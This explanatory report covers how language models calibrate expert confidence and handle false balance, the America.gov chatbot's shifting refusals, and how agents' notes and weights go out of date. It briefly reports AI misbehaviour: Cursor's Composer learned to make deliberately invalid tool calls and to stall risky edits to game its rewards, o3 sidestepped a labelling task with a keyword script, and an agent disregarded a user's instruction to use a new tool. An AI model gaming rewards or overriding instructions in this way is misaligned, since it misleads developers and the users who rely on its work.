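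A test can also ask who holds which view, such as how many judges dissented from a ruling or which parties support a bill. These questions can be graded even when the dispute has no agreed answer. But people change their minds, so each question needs a date, or the model may lose points for reporting a position that a party has since dropped.

### Matching the confidence of climate scientists

The IPCC's reports are an unusually good record of expert opinion because their authors attach a confidence level to many statements. The level, from low to very high, reflects the amount and quality of the evidence and how much scientists agree. Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 of these statements and asked models to supply the hidden confidence levels for a test set of 300.

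Random guessing among the four levels would score 25 percent. Three college-educated people without climate expertise averaged 36.2 percent. The best model without a search engine, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 48.7 percent, about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. A small classifier trained on the other 7,794 statements scored 53.7 percent, better than any of them.

Some of this skill is probably just recognizing how confident the wording sounds. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 statements one by one and eventually wrote a short program that looked for certain words. For example, the program chose high confidence for "very likely" and medium for "suggest". It contained no information about the climate but scored 40.7 percent, more than the human volunteers.

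To measure overconfidence, the researchers numbered the levels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and subtracted the scientists' average from the model's. Nearly all the models were overconfident, especially on statements that the scientists had rated low or medium. But a model can have an average error near zero and still judge badly. If four statements have true levels of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a model that answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 gets every one wrong, yet its average error is zero. The small model Gemma 2B had almost no bias, at +0.010, but its accuracy was only 33.9 percent.

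The experiment on longer reasoning used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied how many tokens it could spend thinking.

| Thinking allowed | Accuracy on IPCC statements |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64 to 192 tokens (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens (the maximum) | 41.7% |

The model's overconfidence rose from 6 percent with no reasoning to 21.3 percent with 384 tokens. The researchers conclude that more reasoning consistently harms calibration, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. Accuracy seemed to rise with a little reasoning and fall with more, then returned to its starting level at the maximum. With only 300 statements, an accuracy score near 42 percent is also uncertain by five or six points either way.

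A second test supports the result on overconfidence. The researchers used 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has graded by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Turning on reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 66.9 to 62.4 percent, and its overconfidence rose from 15.6 to 35.6 percent with 320 reasoning tokens. One plausible explanation is that, without new evidence, reasoning mostly produces more arguments for the answer the model was already likely to give.

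Lacombe and colleagues note that expert confidence also changes. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified coffee as possibly carcinogenic in 1991 and moved it to "not classifiable" in 2016. A model may still give the older classification, since people had 25 years to repeat it in writing.

### False balance and false certainty

A model creates false balance when it gives a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one, and readers may conclude that a settled matter is open. It makes the opposite error, false certainty, when it presents one side of an open question as the answer. People who worry most about false balance cite the years when news reports paired one climate scientist with one skeptic. Others worry more about false certainty because expert majorities are sometimes wrong and a few companies' models now answer questions for more than a billion people.

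A model can misstate expert opinion by giving both sides equal weight (false balance) or by presenting a disputed claim as settled (false certainty). Which error is larger depends on the share of experts, *m*, who accept the claim. Equal weight implies an even split, so false balance is off by *m* − 0.5, and false certainty is off by 1 − *m*. If 95 percent of experts accept the claim, false balance is off by 45 percentage points and false certainty by 5. If 60 percent do, the errors are 10 and 40 points. The two are equal at 75 percent, although a developer may reasonably consider one error more harmful.

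OpenAI and Anthropic try to guard against both errors. Under OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, a model should be objective by default, describe the significant views fairly, and weight each by its support. On moral questions, it should generally lay out the considerations without taking a side, but it should clearly condemn wrongs such as slavery.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to think and act. On contested political questions, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral wording, and generally not volunteer its own opinion. This reticence applies mainly to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like the answer.

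OpenAI's rule depends mostly on how much support each view has, while Anthropic's depends more on why people disagree. The two rules would often lead to the same answer, and both can fail when opinion has changed since training, because a model's idea of how much support a view has comes largely from its training data. A model that follows either rule faithfully may still present two sides of a dispute that has since been settled, or present an old view as certain after the consensus has broken down.

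### The America.gov chatbot

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions from about 29,000 government websites. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and the federal General Services Administration operates it (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The chatbot soon contradicted President Trump, who falsely claims to have won the 2020 election. When the Associated Press asked about that election, the chatbot answered that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome.

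Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the chatbot began refusing that question as political before Trump had finished speaking at the launch. It gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The answers are matters of public record, and none of these questions is disputed in any of the four senses above. They are political only in that some people don't welcome the answers.

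CNN's fact-checker, Daniel Dale, concluded the next day that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot so that it would no longer debunk Trump's claims. Dale also said the accurate answers had relied on official federal information, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reports that a White House official told Dale that America.gov would "continue to be updated" with more features and the most accurate federal information. The official added that the president and administration "have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election", but did not confirm or deny in either remark that anyone told the chatbot to stop answering.

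The headline on Weissert's article in *Fortune* states as fact that the White House made the chatbot stop, but the article reports only that the site began modifying its answers. Other reports describe inconsistent behavior. Legum found that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused it in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by evening. On Wednesday it refused to tell Dale about inflation. Yet it contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden had been the worst ever that same day, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

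Even people who asked at about the same time got different responses. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer Lotz at about 9:15 on Wednesday morning. It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By late afternoon, it was answering Lotz again.

### New evidence or new instructions?

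New evidence can't explain these changes, because Biden's total of 306 electoral votes did not change between Tuesday morning and Tuesday afternoon. New evidence would also normally lead to a different answer with a new source, but here the answer disappeared. The refusals during the launch covered several unrelated facts, all with the same stated reason. That pattern suggests a new instruction or filter, though it does not show who ordered it or why.

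The mixed results on Wednesday have other possible explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that such questions may fall right at the edge of what a model classifies as too political, so the result depends on chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed that chance could be the cause but said the guardrails could also be steering answers toward what the president wants.

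An outsider could tell some of these apart by asking many times. If a chatbot refuses a question half the time, two tries will produce an answer and then a refusal a quarter of the time, so a pair of screenshots proves little. Ten answers followed by ten refusals would happen by chance only about one time in a million. The repeats should be more than two hours apart, since otherwise they may be copies of one stored answer. They should also use the same wordings, because Lotz found that different wordings sometimes brought different responses.

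Comparison questions would help identify the rule the chatbot follows. If it names the winner of the 1988 election but not of the 2020 one, it isn't avoiding past elections in general. If it checks false claims by Democrats but refuses to check Trump's, the rule favors one side. A tester could also give Gemini and Grok the same government documents directly. If both still answer, the change probably comes from the site's instructions or filters rather than the models, although the site may use different versions of the models.

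Asking the chatbot about its instructions is less useful. It told Lotz that it could not "share or reconstruct" them, and even a detailed reply might have been made up.

An operator can also change a chatbot's answers by editing its sources, without changing its instructions. America.gov relies on government websites, so officials could edit a page and the chatbot might then cite the new version. This would look the same as a response to new evidence. To detect it, an outsider would need saved copies of the old pages, as well as sources the federal government doesn't control, such as the states' certified election results.

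The simplest remedy would be for operators to publish their instructions and date every change, so that anyone could compare those dates with when answers changed. When Lotz asked the GSA about America.gov's guardrails, the agency did not immediately respond.

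## What goes out of date in an agent that runs for months?

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so it can use tools, keep notes and work on a task over many steps. Everything it relies on can go out of date while it runs, and switching to a newer model replaces only the knowledge stored in the weights. In experiments from 2026, agents often acted on an outdated note when they could have looked up the correction, and models repeated an old fact even when the prompt contained the correction.

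Suppose a company has an agent deal with its suppliers for a year. The agent can hold an outdated fact in five places.

| Place | Example | Its information dates from | What brings it up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How to use an accounting program | The training cutoff | A newer model |
| Instructions | "Get approval for orders over $5,000" | The last time someone edited them | Another edit |
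| Stored notes | The name of a supplier's sales contact | The evidence behind each note | A new observation, if the agent connects it to the note |
| Saved documents | A price list | The day the agent copied it | Downloading it again |
| Plans | Next month's delivery schedule | The oldest fact behind the plan | Making the plan again |

Plans are the hardest of these to keep current, because a plan rarely lists its assumptions. If a supplier closes a warehouse, the agent may correct its note about the warehouse and still follow a delivery schedule that depends on it. *PACMI* (2026) therefore proposes recording which memories depend on which. When one memory changed, the agent would then reconsider those that depend on it, such as restaurant suggestions or assumptions about a user's commute.

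Switching to a newer model can also cause problems, because the old notes stay and the new model may rely on them even when its own training data is more recent.

### Old versions in new code

Coding agents provide the best evidence of outdated knowledge in the weights, because software libraries change quickly and have numbered releases. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave two coding agents 60 tasks, such as setting up a Python project for heavy matrix computations. The tasks never named a library, so each agent had to choose one and declare a version. In runs that used the expected library, Claude Opus 5.5 declared a version older than the latest release 29 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 39 percent of the time.

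Most of Opus's outdated versions came from GitHub Actions, a system for running scripts automatically when code changes. It has no install command that looks up the latest version, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, and all 30 of each agent's runs were outdated. In one case they wrote version 4 of a common component when 7.0.1 was current. With Python's and JavaScript's package systems, where the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest release, neither agent had an outdated run. Without GitHub Actions, the overall rates would have been 10 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek. So the same model can write current or outdated code, depending on whether its procedure includes a lookup.

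Looking up the latest version doesn't always help. DeepSeek twice checked an index that was out of date, and once it found the newest release of a database connector but chose an older one "for predictability". Some of the older versions were deliberate choices for compatibility, so not all of them were mistakes.

An agent may even reject a new tool after a user names it. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes a test with a new command-line tool for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing platform. The agent used the old tool from memory. When the testers told it to use the new one, it treated the instruction as imprecise and used the old one again. Microsoft doesn't report how often this happened, and the new tool's name may have contributed because it is easy to mistake for a description of the old tool.

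In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) of Google tested models on 117 requests for code that uses Gemini. An answer failed if it used a retired version of Google's software development kit (SDK), the library that programs use to call the model. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8 percent of the requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28 percent. The researchers also gave the models a "skill", a short set of instructions with current names, sample code and links to the documentation. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*.

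Agents also use outdated names for AI models. Google warns in its documentation that coding agents often suggest retired models such as Gemini 1.5. Conffab's talk summary *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era* describes Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash writing code with model names that no longer worked. Neither source reports how often this happens.

Instructions can correct outdated weights, but they also go out of date. Schmid and McDonald note that users have to update skills by hand, so old copies could eventually do more harm than good. One of the rules Google recommends for coding projects is to always use a particular SDK, which will be wrong as soon as Google replaces that SDK. Another is to consult the live documentation before writing any Gemini code, which will still work after the SDK changes.

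### A note is no newer than its evidence

An agent's own note can look like fresh evidence because it has a recent date. Suppose a model with a September 2022 cutoff runs an agent in March 2024. The agent writes, from its training, that Tom Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania, and the program stamps the note "March 2024". The note contains nothing newer than September 2022, but when the agent reads it in May, it looks like evidence that Wolf was still governor 18 months after the cutoff.

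The agent would have written the same note whether or not Wolf had left office, so the note should not change its confidence. But if the agent starts out 60 percent confident that Wolf is governor, and mistakes the note for an independent report that is nine times as likely to appear if he is, its odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5, which is 93 percent confidence. Making the same mistake with a second note copied from the first would raise its confidence above 99 percent.

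To prevent this, the program could store with each note the date the agent wrote it and the date of the newest evidence behind it. It could also record whether the note came from the model's memory, a user or a document. When the agent condenses old notes into a new summary, each fact should keep its original evidence date.

Rewriting can also remove signs that a fact was temporary. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three models turned pairs of statements into notes. The statements in each pair differed only in verb form, such as "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may not last, and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the "am working" form to something like "The user works at Corvida" but kept the verb form of the plain statement, and the reverse never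 happened.

The researchers found the same one-way loss in all 11 models they tested and in three released memory systems (mem0, Graphiti and Letta). Graphiti flattened 47 statements in this way, and 40 of the resulting notes were identical to the ones it wrote from the plain statements, so no later reader could recover the difference from them.

Panthi and colleagues tested whether the difference matters by giving models a dated note and a user request. The model could act on the note or first ask the user to confirm it. When the notes were eight months old, GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64 percent of the "works" notes and 40 percent of the "is working" notes. Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap in the same direction, while Kimi K2.6 acted without asking more often on the "is working" notes. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note at least a month old, whichever verb form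 it used. The researchers did not measure how often acting without asking led to a mistake.

### Two hundred notes after six months

Accurate notes still go out of date. Suppose an agent has 200 notes, all true on the day it wrote them. Suppose also that each fact changes at a rate of 0.2 a year, or once every five years on average. By the change-rate formula, the chance that a given fact has changed after six months is 1 − exp(−0.2 × 0.5), or 9.5 percent, so about 19 of the 200 notes would be outdated.

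A task that relies on several notes is much more exposed. If it uses ten, the chance that at least one is outdated is

1 − exp(−0.1)¹⁰ = 1 − exp(−1) ≈ 63%.

| Time since the notes were written | Outdated notes out of 200 | Chance that a task using ten notes includes an outdated one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 | 15% |
| 3 months | 10 | 39% |
| 6 months | 19 | 63% |
| 12 months | 36 | 86% |

The last column assumes that the facts change independently of one another. If all ten notes named staff at one supplier, a single reorganization might change them all. In the extreme case where the facts only ever change together, the chance that at least one note is outdated is 9.5 percent instead of 63 percent, but whenever one is outdated, all ten are.

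The table also assumes the notes are all the same age. If the agent had written them at a steady pace over the six months, about ten of the 200 would be outdated, and the task would have a 39 percent chance of including one. Not every outdated note spoils a task. An old job title in an email does less harm than an old bank account number in a payment.

### When the old fact and its correction are both stored

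An agent that has recorded a change may still retrieve the old note. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on simulated conversations with 12 users, with about 52 sessions per user. Some facts changed during the conversations. Others stayed the same, but a later remark falsely contradicted them.

| Memory system | Changed facts: correct answers | Changed facts: right note among the top three | Unchanged facts: correct answers despite a false remark |
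|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 50% | 78% | 19% |
| Memobase | 41% | 59% | 42% |
| Letta | 40% | 54% | 22% |
| MemOS | 38% | 55% | 44% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 52% | 26% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 20% | 19% |

LangMem retrieved the right note for 78 percent of the questions about changed facts but answered only 50 percent correctly. So for at least 28 percent of the questions, it retrieved the right note and still answered wrong, which better search can't fix.

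LangMem was also the best system at following real changes and tied for the worst at resisting false ones, as one would expect from a system that simply favors newer statements. But MemOS and Memobase resisted false remarks more than twice as often and did only somewhat worse on real changes, so a system can improve at one task without giving up the other. All six systems ran on a small GPT-5 model, and a stronger model might use the retrieved notes better.

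These tests mostly concern direct updates. In ordinary conversation, a user may reveal a change without mentioning the old fact, such as by complaining about noise in their new apartment. *STALE* (2026) tests whether a system can recognize that such a remark makes an older memory outdated, along with anything that depended on it.

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, studied why a model might ignore a correction it has been given, using invented facts and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt contained a text with an outdated fact and a sentence correcting it. Each question required combining two facts, and Shepard kept only questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and wrongly from the old one.

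The model answered 34 percent of the questions correctly when a single correction appeared next to the old text. In most other cases it repeated the outdated fact. When the correction was one of 512 updates, the score fell to 9 percent. Replacing the other updates with sentences that revised nothing lowered the score much less, so most of the decline came from the competing updates, not the prompt's length. Retrieving only the most relevant updates raised the score to 24 percent.

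The wording of the correction mattered far more. The model used a correction 93 percent of the time when the correction repeated the question it answered, but only 11 percent of the time when it gave just a labeled value. The model also adopted false values 88 percent of the time when they came with the question, so this wording would work about as well for planted corrections.

Shepard also tested memories computed in advance, where the system saves the model's internal state after one reading of a long document instead of rereading it for every request. A correction had nearly the same effect whether Shepard put it in the prompt as text or inserted it into the saved state with the old text in view. Shepard advises rebuilding the saved memory when its facts change and using added corrections only until the rebuild is done.

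### Can the weights keep up instead?

Putting new facts directly into the weights would avoid the search for the right note, but the model would still need to know when each fact applies. *Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who first prefers Boston and later Seattle. The model should answer Boston when asked about a time before the change and Seattle when asked about a time after it.

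Researchers stored dated facts in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, attached to a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. The model received the question and the current time as a set of numbers, but no written dates. In an early test, it recalled 92 of 100 facts, so the adapter could store them. The researchers then tested 62 pairs of questions, each with one question set before a change and one set after it, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right.

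| Method | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Facts in an adapter | 0 of 62 |
| Full dated history in the prompt | 59 of 62 |
| Four retrieved records with dates | 62 of 62 |

The questions concerned facts that were seven days old, an age the researchers had excluded from the adapter's training. At ages it had trained on, the adapter usually gave the right version of a fact a higher probability than the wrong one. It evidently learned particular combinations of fact and age, but not a rule it could apply to a new age. An AI assistant graded the answers with no independent human check, but even if every ambiguous answer had counted as correct, the adapters would have got at most one pair right in the main test. A larger model or a better training method might do better.

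Companies are nevertheless pursuing this approach. Engram, a startup unrelated to that paper, launched with $98 million in funding and had Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey as early partners (Quartz, 2026). It aims to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes Engram's Microsoft 365 work as a pilot and lists Cartridges, a kind of compact trained memory, among the company's technical foundations.

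Shepard also tested Cartridges and found that keeping them current takes a lot of compute. Training one further on only the new material took little, but after 13 rounds it was no better than a memory that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the older training data preserved its quality and took about half as much compute as training from scratch. Repeated edits to a model's weights can also damage other knowledge, so neither Cartridges nor weight editing yet offers a low-compute way to keep up with frequent changes.

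At least one deployed system updates its weights continually. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the weights. It then runs its standard tests and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline. In a comparative test with real users, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13 percent.

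These updates teach the model how to behave, and any new facts it learns are incidental. A user who rejects code for a retired library gives the model some reason to avoid that library, but Jackson and colleagues don't measure whether Composer's factual knowledge becomes more current. Because the reward comes from users, it avoids the tendency of majority-vote rewards to favor an old answer because it is common. But Composer still learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those examples instead of penalizing them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor changed the rewards to correct both habits.

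### Which notes should an agent check?

An agent with unreliable notes can check them against their sources, but it usually can't check them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how agents choose which to check. In the main scenario, an agent inherited six notes about a business and could look up the records behind two of them. One note banned a discount that had lost customers. A newer record had withdrawn the ban, and the agent would have learned this by looking up the note. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

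The six models in the main experiment, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the outdated ban in 77 percent of cases. They rarely looked up the note that stated the ban, but in all 32 cases where they did, they followed the newer record. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups for that note, decisions matched the newer record 97 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. Ten other models showed the same pattern, with a somewhat smaller gain.

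The agents evidently treated a firm statement as settled. They looked up a note's source in 67 percent of cases when the note left out the ban and the bad result, and in 20 percent when it included them. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note did not clearly change what they checked. But a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on a possible action raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points in a related test.

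That rule suited the test because the outdated note stated a limit. It would be less useful if the note stated a permission, such as a supplier's approval that someone had since revoked. Checking was also unusually reliable in the experiment, since every lookup returned the newest record. With four lookups instead of two, the agents checked the important note in 89 percent of cases, so the problem may be much smaller when agents can make more checks.

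### Designing an agent that can grow old

A developer can store a date, a source and an expiry date with each note. Experiments support parts of this approach. Siavoshian and colleagues got perfect scores with dated records. In an exploratory test by Panthi and colleagues, notes that kept the user's original words restored the difference that rewritten notes had erased for GLM-5.2. The evidence on expiry dates is mixed. In one test, models nearly always treated a fact as unknown once its stated end date had passed, but in another they used 59 or 60 of 60 expired facts. The first test showed the note's date and today's date and let the model answer "unknown", which may explain the different results. A safer design would have the program withhold expired notes until the agent renews them.

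An empty expiry field can mislead a model. When Graphiti's notes included the line "valid until: not set", models became more confident that temporary-sounding facts were still true. The program should leave an empty field out or estimate an expiry date from how often such facts change.

An agent that keeps the old value beside the new one can answer questions about the past and undo a false update, but the program has to choose which value to show. In an early test by Siavoshian and colleagues, a model given four retrieved records correctly answered only 11 percent of questions about the time before a change, because the records could include some from after the date in question. Removing those later records raised the score to 88 percent. Shepard's results with large numbers of updates also suggest keeping old versions in storage but out of the ordinary prompt.

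Experiments also support rechecking facts before an irreversible step, such as a payment, although none tested irreversible steps specifically. Sharma and colleagues built a program that compares each library version with the official registry before a coding agent can save it, so the check doesn't depend on the model recognizing that it is uncertain. If the version is outdated, the program blocks the change and reports the latest one. In the outdated runs, agents ended up with the latest release 93 percent of the time for Opus and 96 percent for DeepSeek.

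When an agent can't check everything, it should start with facts that change quickly and matter to the decision. In the example of ten notes, checking two at random lowers the chance of using an outdated one only from 63 to 55 percent. If the facts in two of the notes change an average of 0.8 times a year and those in the other eight 0.05 times, the chance is still 63 percent without checks, but checking the two fast-changing notes lowers it to 18 percent. This assumes that each check reveals the current fact.

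Retesting calibration on fresh questions is sensible, but this recommendation is based on reasoning rather than an experiment with long-running agents. A developer could write new questions every month from current sources, have the agent answer them with its usual notes and tools, and compare its confidence with its accuracy. Grouping the results by the age of the evidence would show where confidence is too high. With 100 questions and accuracy near 80 percent, the margin of error is about 8 points, so detecting a small decline would take more questions. A system like Composer would need frequent retests even if no facts changed, because its weights keep changing.

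Using an overseer (a second model that reviews the agent's actions) with a different training cutoff from the agent's also seems wise, though nobody appears to have tested this on agents. If both models learned that version 4 of a component is current, the overseer will probably approve its use. It may also object when the agent looks up version 7 and uses it instead, much as the graders in Lee and colleagues' experiment marked answers wrong when the answer key contradicted their memory.

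An overseer's later training cutoff helps only with changes that happened before that cutoff. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1, with a cutoff of June 2026, oversees an agent running on Claude Fable 5, with a cutoff of January 2026. By the end of 2026, eleven months have passed since the agent's cutoff, and the overseer's training could cover changes from at most the first five. The overseer needs to search for the rest itself rather than rely on the agent's notes.
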